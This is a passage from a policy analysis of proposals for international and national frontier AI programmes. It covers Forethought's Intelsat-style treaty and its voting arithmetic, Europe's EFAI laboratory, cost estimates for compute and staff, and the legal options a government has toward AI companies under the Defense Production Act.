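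Taiwan is missing from the list, although its company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Forethought leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely, and would invite both China and Taiwan to join later as ordinary members. This is a large concession, because the plan relies on TSMC to expand production and put the project's orders first, but gives Taiwan no part in the founding negotiations.

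Forethought wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before making a deal with the United States, because they would bargain better together. They could offer money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI products or build a rival programme. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The plan therefore needs two founding texts, an agreement within the coalition and a treaty with the United States, but Forethought has drafted only the treaty.

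Members would contribute money, goods or services. They would train models above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval, and would accept oversight to check that these models did not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. In return, members would receive a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy advanced chips. The 10^27 FLOP threshold is a thousand times the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 for a worldwide ban.

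Countries that stayed outside could still benefit if they were "in good standing". To qualify, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Under the draft treaty it would receive:

- a fraction of the profits;
- the right to buy access to some of the organisation's models, and to trade in products that AI had developed;
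- a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a fair share of resources that became newly valuable.

All other countries would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought intends this as the enforcement mechanism, and it gives small countries a strong reason to comply. The incentive is weaker for China, which has its own AI companies and a large domestic market. The profits might not be much of an incentive either. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the equity from the equal half.

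All these terms would be interim, and the deadline for replacing them could fall as late as five years after AGI. The delay avoids fixing rules before anyone knows how the technology turns out, which fits Forethought's stated aim of avoiding permanent commitments. But the other founders have the most bargaining power before AGI exists, while the project still needs their chips, money and researchers. They could be negotiating the permanent terms up to five years after those contributions stopped being essential. The draft also has no rule for a missed deadline. The interim text could reduce the danger by including a default, such as a cap on any one country's votes that takes effect automatically on the deadline.

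### Counting the votes

Forethought would give votes in proportion to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later members and other investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity but not vote with it.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty lists these as:

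- which AI company gets the development contract;
- limits on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave;
- when to deploy a model;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to refuse a willing applicant;
- whether a country is in good standing;
- how to enforce the agreement;
- amendments to the treaty itself.

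If all the equity is voted, the nine founders together hold 67%, just over the two-thirds they need. If even one average-sized founder withheld its vote, the rest would need votes from non-founders. The United States holds 52%, so nothing can pass without its consent, but it needs another 14.7 points to pass a measure. It could get them without any other founder if friendly countries held enough of the 33% that the founders don't hold.

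The result changes if the count excludes equity that cannot vote. The draft gives votes in proportion to equity but bars companies from voting, and it does not say what happens to their share of the votes. Suppose companies hold 22 of the 23 points on sale and the count excludes them. The total is then 78 points, and the 52 held by the United States are exactly two thirds, which would let it make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

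The same problem could arise on the first day, before anyone has bought the equity on sale. If unsold shares do not count either, only 77 points carry votes, and the United States has 67.5% of them. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. Among buyers, the main proposal denies votes only to companies and individuals, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which these countries do not have.

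| Which equity counts | Total points | US share of the votes | Can the US make a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No; it needs 14.7 more points |
| All except the shares of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No; it needs 8 more points |
| All except 22 points held by companies | 78 | 66.7% | Yes |
| All except the 23 points on sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The nine founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

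The main proposal guards against this result by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would need five partners to pass one, and any four founders could block it, however little equity they held. This is closer to the equal votes in CERN's Council than it would appear from the 52% alone, and it does not depend on how the shares are counted.

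Intelsat's 1964 rule would also help. It required important decisions to have a margin of votes above the largest member's own, so that member could never decide them alone, whatever its share. The 40% cap on any member's votes in Intelsat's definitive agreement would do more, but the United States would probably not accept it at first.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

The draft treaty omits the founders' consent and other protections that are in the main proposal. It requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, so the United States could have sole control under three of the five ways of counting in the table.

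| Subject | Main proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | Two thirds of votes |
| Kill switches in the data centres | Leaders of every founding country have access | Nothing |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders, if technically feasible | Nothing |
| Board of governors | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | Nothing |
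| Data centres | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding countries | Half in the United States, half in "a Founding Member country or countries" |

Forethought explains that the kill switches and split weights are meant to guard against an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists. They are the other founders' main physical protection, and without them a government that signed the treaty would have to rely on its votes. The wording on data centres is a smaller slip but could matter as much. Because the United States is a founding member, the clause, read literally, would allow every data centre to be on American soil.

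The list of major decisions has gaps as well. It omits changes to the compute threshold, which the draft lets the organisation make over time. The United States could therefore lower the threshold by itself and bring other members' research under the organisation's control. The list also omits the appointment of the experts who decide when AGI has arrived, although their decision can start the five-year clock for the permanent terms.

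Other omissions would stop a lawyer from using the text at all. It has no rule on how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, or on how a state can leave. CERN's twenty articles covered both. The section on non-members also has "members" where it must mean "non-members", which makes it unclear who has to prove good standing. The board of governors would need attention if someone restored it, because New Zealand could miss the 1% needed for a seat. The eight smaller founders share 15%, an average of just under 1.9% each, but New Zealand would fall below 1% if they divided it by the size of their economies.

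These problems show how a safeguard can disappear between an outline and a treaty without anyone deciding to give it up, though they are not a serious criticism of a note that its author presents as work in progress. Drafters could prevent this with a table that lists every promise in the proposal beside the clause that carries it out. They should also calculate the votes on the first day, after each sale of equity, and with companies holding as much equity as the rules allow. For physical safeguards, the treaty could forbid the first large training run until every founder has tested its kill switch.

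### The European Future AI Initiative

In December 2026 a group of European governments announced a research laboratory before founding it. The French presidency's statement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), names seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI): Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Working with the European Commission, they plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment and create the laboratory.

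The seven launched it on 2 December at a summit in Paris. Ursula von der Leyen spoke there about the past year's American and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology and called for investment where dependence is most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

According to Libnanews, the states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) to pool their own computing capacity with some from the European level. The consortium will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. This structure separates the states' control of the public computers from the daily running of the research, and lets more states join the consortium later without changing the laboratory.

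The laboratory's scientific aims include models that predict how physical scenes change, new learning methods, simulation, and tools to speed up scientific discovery. Its future management will choose the first programmes. An advisory committee will help select that management and write the rules for sharing out public computing time. The committee's members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a director in Germany's Max Planck network. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, as another member.

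The firmest commitment is from private partners, which have pledged €800 million over five years in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German Schwarz retail group. The Élysée puts the total for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls this "initial funding", although some of it is not cash. Libnanews notes that the launch statement does not give each company's share or the sum that will reach the laboratory.

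The governments' own contribution is less certain. They are studying whether to provide 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. That would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously. How useful they would be depends on their type and on whether the laboratory could use enough of them together for a single large experiment. Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment is still undecided.

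A good deal more remains undecided:

- which sites would supply the computing time;
- who will lead the laboratory;
- which licences will cover its results, its models and their weights.

The founders need to settle the licences early because they want both open science and new companies that profit from the results. A spin-off may want exclusive rights to a model that the laboratory has promised to publish. The consortium's voting rule also matters, since the consortium will own the laboratory. The states could vote equally or according to the computing time they give, and the second option would favour whichever government offered the most hours. Even if the consortium gives no formal vote to the companies pledging most of the announced resources, it could find it hard to refuse them if the laboratory depends on their chips and engineers. Hoos and Irgens, who wanted public money only, would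 object to this arrangement.

EFAI also has a much narrower remit than Intelsat for AGI. The announced plan does not stop anyone else from training models, so EFAI needs no compute threshold, trade penalties or inspectors. An EDIC is therefore sufficient, and seven governments can proceed without waiting for the United States. But the laboratory would protect Europe from a cut-off like the one in June 2026 only if it produced a model good enough to replace the American ones and the states had computers to run it for the public as well as for research.

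The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) described a similar earlier plan for a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission were to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG called for a clear mission, a structure for sharing resources, suitable security and leaders with both technical and political skill. EFAI may be that plan under a new name, with more members and a later date. If so, the governments had most of a year to settle these points before the Paris summit.

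The organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. By then the states have to complete their national procedures, set up the consortium and the company, appoint the management and reserve the computing time. Draft statutes with a voting rule and a licence policy would have let the states begin their national procedures as soon as the summit ended.

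## Money, computing power and staff

Besides founding documents, a design needs a year-by-year budget, a compute and site plan with delivery dates, and a staffing plan. These depend on one another. The number of chips determines how much electricity is needed, which limits the choice of sites, and the slowest site or grid connection can decide when training begins. Delay is expensive because AI chips last about four years, according to the Centre for Future Generations, while Chatham House reports that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year. The budget therefore has to specify annual spending as well as the total. Thirty billion euros spent in two years could buy one large cluster of current chips, but spread evenly over ten years it would buy small batches, and the first would wear out before the last arrived.

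Public research bodies have little experience of spending at this rate. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could reach AGI, puts the cost of building CERN's Large Hadron Collider at about $475 million a year for ten years, and that of the Human Genome Project at about $400 million a year for 13. The two costed plans below would cost roughly 20 times and 250 times as much per year as building the collider did.

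### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations published its cost estimates in a 2024 report, and its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, designs an institution to match them. The institution would do fundamental research on making AI reliable and understandable, use the results to train large models, build applications in fields such as cybersecurity, and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on compute and staff would go to fundamental research, because the centre expects that money would otherwise shift to work with quicker results.

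Much of the structure comes from ARPA, the US defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Each programme director would pursue one ambitious goal for five to seven years, mostly by funding teams at universities and companies. Before receiving full funding, directors would spend three months defending their plans to the leadership and outside experts. The centre would be satisfied if about a tenth of the programmes met their goals. A second track would employ permanent teams at a secure central site for work that is sensitive or needs long collaboration, such as training the largest models. A separate group of "systems engineers" would connect the programmes with one another and with industry.

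A board of political representatives from the member countries would decide strategy and leave daily management to the institution's leaders. Two expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still serves the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Companies could advise but would not control anything.

The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in work with lower security requirements. Strategic decisions could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders, but the blueprint leaves both thresholds to negotiation.

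The 2024 report from the Centre for Future Generations gives the costs and the assumptions behind them:

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, at about €65,000 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment at €14 million per MW |
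| Networking between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The report publishes its assumptions, which makes the budget easy to check. Most of the figures follow from them, but the electricity figure is slightly too high. Under the report's assumptions about use and cooling, three years of power would cost about €0.9 billion. The difference is small compared with the total budget, and a higher electricity price would easily eliminate it.

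On these figures, staff, electricity and operations would cost about €2.3 billion a year once the data centres were running. Replacing the chips and networking every four years would add an average of €4.5 billion a year. Staying the same size would therefore cost nearly €7 billion a year, about as much as EuroHPC has for the whole of 2021 to 2027. The centre asks for long-term commitments and cites CERN's seven-year minimum membership, but it gives no figure for the fourth year onwards.

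The €30–35 billion would come from the EU budget, member governments and private partners, but the blueprint does not specify each funder's share. Renting out spare compute and licensing models would bring in income later. The institution would publish its models' weights at first, license riskier models to vetted companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself.

The 2024 report recommends one hub for staff and between one and five computing campuses. Chips exchange data constantly during training, so spreading them across every member country, as governments will want, would slow them down. The Centre for Future Generations thought a campus with 40,000 superchips could train models that matched those leading companies were developing in 2024.

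The blueprint recommends a Joint Undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses, because it can be set up quickly. EuroHPC started work ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also set its own pay, but EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring terms and struggled to recruit. A European Court of Auditors report, quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, found that EuroHPC had managed to hire only 21 more people, for a total of 36, whereas the proposed institution would need 3,000.

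The timetable is the weakest part of the plan. It gives durations for the individual programmes but no schedule for ordering chips, connecting power or hiring the first thousand staff. The 2024 report sized the cluster to compete with leading companies by 2026, and the 2025 blueprint kept the same budget. No European programme of that size was running by the end of 2026, so a government that adopted the plan now would have to recalculate how many chips it needs.

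### Pooling what middle-sized economies have

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the November 2025 memo that calls for a joint effort by "bridge powers", starts from the uneven distribution of the world's compute. It puts the US share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China has 231,000, and the other G7 countries have 79,000 combined.

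The shares are probably more reliable than the totals. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Microsoft alone reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. Those chips vary in speed, but the number suggests that the American count leaves out many chips. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* also finds that the United States and China together control more than 90% of AI data-centre capacity.

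The memo argues that countries would save money by sharing the cost of training a model, because that cost is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do. The cost of answering users' requests, by contrast, grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users. The memo projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

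These projections assume that past growth rates continue, and the memo warns that this method has significant limitations. The projections may well be too low. Anthropic's chief executive has predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, while the memo projects $1.1 billion. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a training run on it. At that ratio, a $6.6 billion run in 2028 would need a $66 billion cluster, more than three times the memo's figure.

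Members would pool three things:

- Compute. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five AI Gigafactories with at least 100,000 each by 2027.
- People. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
- Data. Members could share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it.

Member countries could also share pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. Companies in each country would then adapt the shared model to their own languages and industries. This seems the most useful idea in the memo, because members would not each have to pay for the same expensive stage, and their companies would still have something to sell.

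The other claims need more caution. The 87 include people such as a researcher born in France who has spent 20 years in California and might not want to move back. The memo also says that networks of data centres in different countries would do some of the training together, while the Centre for Future Generations thinks that wide dispersal would make training too inefficient. They disagree only in degree, since the memo acknowledges that concentrated compute performs better and proposes a few core facilities. The more than 500,000 chips in its list of European machines do not form a single cluster. The memo puts the cost of the infrastructure in the tens of billions but does not estimate the cost of the whole partnership.

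### Leicht's half-trillion-dollar estimate

Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, tried to price the whole attempt. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it just after the US order that shut down Fable 5 in June. He estimates that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model of its own:

| Item | Cost over four years |
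|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centres using 5–6 gigawatts (GW) | $275–300 billion |
| Political costs, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute and taking over public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
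| Access to foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and claims only that his estimates are of the right order of magnitude. His main assumption is that the project needs about as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that laboratory but might need more compute for research.

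The data centres' price of around $50 billion per GW looks reasonable. The Centre for Future Generations' figures give about €52 billion per GW, although they count only the power of the computing equipment. Stargate, the American data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, has committed $500 billion over four years and aims for 10 GW by 2029, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which also works out at $50 billion per GW. A drafter could use this figure as a first check on any budget, though the three estimates may share some sources.

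Some of the smaller items do not add up. Leicht would pay about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, which comes to $3–5 billion over four years, but he budgets $10 billion. His $3 billion for electricity is too low. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, running 5 GW at full capacity would cost slightly more than that in a single year. Neither error changes the order of magnitude of the total.

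The two plans differ widely on pay. Both assume about 3,000 staff. The Centre for Future Generations would pay them an average of €500,000 a year, while Leicht's $40 billion for his main technical workforce works out at $3.3 million each. Part of the gap arises because American companies pay partly in shares that may become very valuable, which a public project would have to replace with cash. Leicht also sets aside $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving. The lower figure might attract good engineers who already want to live in Europe, but it seems unlikely to attract many people from the leading companies. Leicht thinks most of the engineers have to come from those companies because their staff know unpublished methods.

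The coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Members would commit most of their contributions irrevocably, so that Washington could not easily persuade one of them to leave. Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first clusters opening and, if things go well, a frontier model about two years after launch.

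All of this depends on American chips, and the US government could block their export. Leicht says the coalition should counter this by threatening to withhold things that American companies need, above all the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. He calls this highly risky, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining tool to protect the project instead of negotiating access to American models.

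### How large could a US project get?

The amount a single rich country could spend is also a useful yardstick. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* looks at how much compute the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion.

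Epoch AI estimates that if the government spent $244 billion a year for three years, it could carry out a 100-day training run of about 1.2×10^29 FLOP, roughly two years before the existing trend would reach that size. Epoch AI describes this as about 10,000 times the size of the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Based on its own estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the ratio is closer to 5,700.

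The calculation starts from the H100, which does about 2.2×10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its cost. At that rate, the full $732 billion would buy about 1.4×10^29 FLOP in 100 days if every chip ran at full speed. Chips in real training runs fall well short of that speed, so reaching 1.2×10^29 FLOP depends on later chips doing more per dollar. The scenario also assumes spending stays at Apollo's peak for three years, whereas the Manhattan Project's monthly spending began to fall after August 1944.

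Electricity might be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would support training runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. A run as large as the one in the Apollo scenario would therefore need a site towards the upper end of that power range, or several sites that could train one model together.

### What 100 million GPU-hours buys

The governments behind the European Future AI Initiative are studying a far smaller contribution: 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), or about 11,400 chips running continuously. Suppose each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's nominal speed in the arithmetic commonly used for training. The total is then:

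100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.4×10^26 FLOP a year.

Blackwell chips are roughly twice as fast, so with those the total would be nearer 3×10^26.

In Epoch AI's data, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, a few months before the European laboratory plans to open. A year's allocation would cover one training run of a size already common by then, and leave little for the experiments that come before it. Five years of H100 time would total about 7×10^26 FLOP, still below the 10^27 at which Forethought's draft treaty would start to require permission.

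At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the year's allocation would be worth $250 million, about half the estimated cost of training Grok-4, a 2025 model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites an estimate of $480 million for that training, excluding staff.

Using a year's allocation in one 100-day run would take about 41,700 chips at once, more than the 32,000 in all eight EuroHPC supercomputers in 2024. If the states offer spare hours on many separate machines, the laboratory could run many medium-sized experiments but not train a large model. That may be enough for the research it has announced.

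### Whether public money can keep pace

The obvious objection to all these plans is that companies will always spend more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's Apollo scenario would spend in three years. At that rate, the five companies would spend the European laboratory's €1 billion in less than a day. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match their spending.

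This comparison overstates what a programme would need. The $700 billion covers five companies that also serve very large numbers of customers, while a public programme has to match only the research and training of one laboratory. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion already allows for this difference. He told the podcast host Tom Reed (2026) that the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He thinks the G7 countries other than the United States, together with Australia and South Korea, could afford the programme, but he doubts that any finance ministry would agree to borrow for a project with no clear market and no protection from American pressure.

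One option is to specialise. Brookings suggests focusing on critical and regulated uses, where customers care more about security and legal control than about price. Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two niches. *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that countries divide specialities among themselves and share enough compute that they could reverse their dependence on foreign suppliers, without trying to make everything themselves. The Centre for Future Generations hopes to find research methods that the big companies have neglected, but Leicht counters that a company with more compute and more researchers would probably find any better method first. Specialising makes good sense for science or safety research, where a programme can produce something valuable without the best general model, but it would not replace a frontier model that a foreign government had switched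 off.

Another option is to stay a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral have tried to do. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* rejects this as a long-term strategy. Followers often rely on models whose weights others have published, and security agencies may stop companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models. Leaders can also reinvest their profits and use their own models to speed up research, which would widen the gap.

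Leicht sees little reason to fund an AI programme that trails the American leaders as a strategic project. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models to a few approved users, followers will not be able to study them and will fall further behind. If it does not restrict them, everyone else can buy the better American product.

That leaves out a temporary cut-off like the one in June 2026. A hospital or ministry that lost its supplier overnight would benefit from a domestic model, even one six months behind the frontier. Leicht accepts that such models are useful for tasks that don't need frontier capabilities, and would encourage companies to build them. Such a model could be worth some public money as insurance for public services, but the budget should then describe it as insurance and base the amount on what those services need.

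The cheapest option is to contract with a leading company. Chatham House suggests that countries offer their special capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj responds to Leicht by proposing that a coalition first use its control of chipmaking equipment and other scarce supplies to bargain for access, and build a model only if that fails. The same coalition could then build the model, so little of the diplomatic work would be wasted. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American laboratories would deepen its dependence on them, and the June order supports her objection.

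Bargaining first still looks better for most governments, because it costs little and they would need the coalition anyway. They should assume that any access they win could end at short notice. A budget in the low billions suits specialised research or insurance for public services. Leicht's estimate is the more realistic starting point for a frontier model, and a design that promises one for €30 billion should explain which of his costs it avoids.

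### What governments can arrange in advance

If Leicht is roughly right about the cost of delay, each day saved on a project of that size is worth about $550 million. Preparation costs far less, and much of it would be useful even if the programme never started.

| What to arrange | Terms to settle early | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Options on chips: a fee for the right to buy later | Quantity, delivery dates and a minimum speed | The US government refuses an export licence |
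| Power connections | Reserved capacity, and who may use it in the meantime | The grid needs reinforcement before it can deliver |
| Cleared sites | Planning permission, cooling, network links and security checks | Local opposition, or a site too small to expand |
| Pay exemptions | A salary range outside civil service scales, and who can approve an offer | The board adds its own restrictions later |
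| Temporary compute | Standby contracts and priority on public supercomputers | Other researchers lose their machines at short notice |

An option to buy chips should specify performance rather than name a particular chip. Naming one could oblige the programme to buy outdated hardware, and stockpiling would be worse, because the chips would lose value in storage. The supplier must also be willing to offer the option. Leicht told Reed that Nvidia's supply is limited, although he thinks the company would welcome more large customers. Because an option does not oblige the US government to allow the export, the buyer should apply for the export licence when it signs the option and order early deliveries from more than one supplier.

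Governments could usefully start with power and sites, because these need decisions from local authorities and grid operators. Leicht lists places with spare electricity, including Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, the nuclear-powered grids of France and Finland, and former industrial areas in Germany. He also notes that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, so a government under pressure can move quickly. Companies could rent a prepared site until the programme needed it, if the lease let the government take it back on a few months' notice.

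An exemption from pay rules costs nothing until the programme uses it, but EuroHPC's experience suggests that the legal freedom to set pay is not enough by itself. The founding instrument could therefore let the director approve offers up to a fixed limit without asking the board. It could also promise fast visas and set out how the programme will compensate recruits for shares they lose by joining. A recruiter could then make the first offers on the day the programme opened.

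## How the programme would deal with AI companies

Hiring engineers one at a time is slow and would not give the programme the chips, trained models and unpublished methods that AI companies have. To get those, a government has to deal with the companies. The table lists the government's main options in order of increasing state control. The terms are typical, and a contract could change many of them.

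| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who directs the staff | What the owners are paid | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying services | The company | The company | The contract price | Continue as before |
| Contracting out development | Whoever the contract names; usually the government if it wants control | The company, to a government specification | Costs plus a fee, or a fixed price | Continue, separately from the government's model |
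| Taking equity | The company | Its managers, with government influence if the shares carry votes | The price of the shares, or nothing if they are a gift | Continue |
| Joint venture of several companies | The venture | A joint board | Shares in the venture | Members keep their old products; the agreement decides who sells the new model |
| Nationalisation | The government | The government | Compensation, which a court may have to set | The government runs, licenses, sells or closes them |

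### From buying services to nationalisation

Buying services is the quickest option, but the company decides what to sell. The US Department of Defense had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to the American Security Project, a think tank. Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department accepted them at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and the two sides fell out. A programme that only buys services also has no copy of the model's weights and no influence over the company's next training run.

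The government can contract out development and still own the result. During the Second World War it financed factories that private firms ran, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, recommends it as a model for AI in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. The Manhattan Project's industrial contractors worked similarly, and Forethought's Intelsat-style plan would also contract out development. In an AI version, the government would own the data centre and the weights, and a company's engineers would train the model there. The contract would have to prohibit taking copies of the weights off the site. It would also have to specify whether the engineers could use what they learned in the company's own products, and a ban on that would be harder to enforce.

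Equity gives the government a share of the profits more reliably than it gives control. In July 2025 the rare earths company MP Materials announced that the Department of Defense would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. The department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the relevant section does not explicitly authorise buying shares. H.R. 7688, which the report describes, would forbid stakes of 15% or more under the Act. It would allow smaller stakes only if the company could not raise the money privately on "commercially reasonable terms". The leading AI companies probably would not qualify, since private investors already put very large sums into them. Even a large shareholder cannot normally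 halt a training run, so a government that wanted this power would need to include it in the share agreement.

The best American precedent for a joint venture is SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen chip companies set up in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The companies set the research agenda and paid half of the $200 million annual budget, and the Department of Defense paid the rest. The consortium could not sell chips. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after the 1996 fiscal year.

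Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium along similar lines. Companies would hold a majority on its board and match the government's funding, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. The consortium would arrange electricity and shared compute, and fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for. It could not develop AGI products of its own. Companies could accept these terms fairly easily because they would keep their best models to themselves. They would find it much harder to agree on a venture that trained a single frontier model, since each would be giving up what it uses to compete. The founding agreement would have to value each company's chips, staff and methods, and specify who could sell the model. The Defense Production Act would remove one obstacle by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements under government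 supervision.

Nationalisation would put the weights, the chips and the company's methods under direct state control. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes for public use. The price would be difficult to settle because much of an AI company's value depends on profits it has not made yet. Employees could resign, so unless the government made the researchers an attractive offer, it might have the existing model but few people who could build the next one. The government would also have to keep the commercial service running, at least for a time, for the businesses that depend on it.

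### What the Defense Production Act allows

A president who did not want to wait for a new law would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. Title I of the Act is the part that can compel a company to act. According to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may do the following to promote national defence:

- require a company to fill the government's order before other customers' orders;
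- require a company to accept an order, if he finds it capable of performing it;
- allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary.

Title III authorises loans, purchases and other financial incentives. Title VII includes the power to demand information, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

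The Act has two important gaps here. Its priority powers exclude contracts of employment, so the president could order chips for the programme but could not compel a researcher to work for it. The Act also no longer lets the president requisition property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, explains. Nationalising an AI company would therefore need another legal basis, most likely a new statute, since the Supreme Court's steel mills ruling is an obstacle to doing it by executive order.

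Lawyers disagree about how far the remaining powers go. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legally safest use is to put the government at the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. It is much less clear that the president can make a company supply something it does not normally make. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency have claimed that he can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have stated such a power clearly if it had intended to grant it. By default, government regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also makes judges sceptical when the executive claims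 vast powers from ambiguous wording.

Much therefore depends on whether a demand is for an existing product or a new one. The table's entries on chips and weights extend Rozenshtein's analysis to what a programme would need.

| Demand | Legal position under Title I |
|---|---|
| Chips before other customers | Strong, since chip companies already sell them |
| Access to an existing model before other customers | Strong |
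| An existing model without the company's limits on use | Disputed; the government would call this the same product on new terms, and the company would call it a new product |
| A copy of the weights | Disputed; a company that sells only access could say it does not supply copies |
| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Weaker; it looks like a new product and raises free speech questions |
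| The company's researchers | None, because the priority powers exclude employment contracts |

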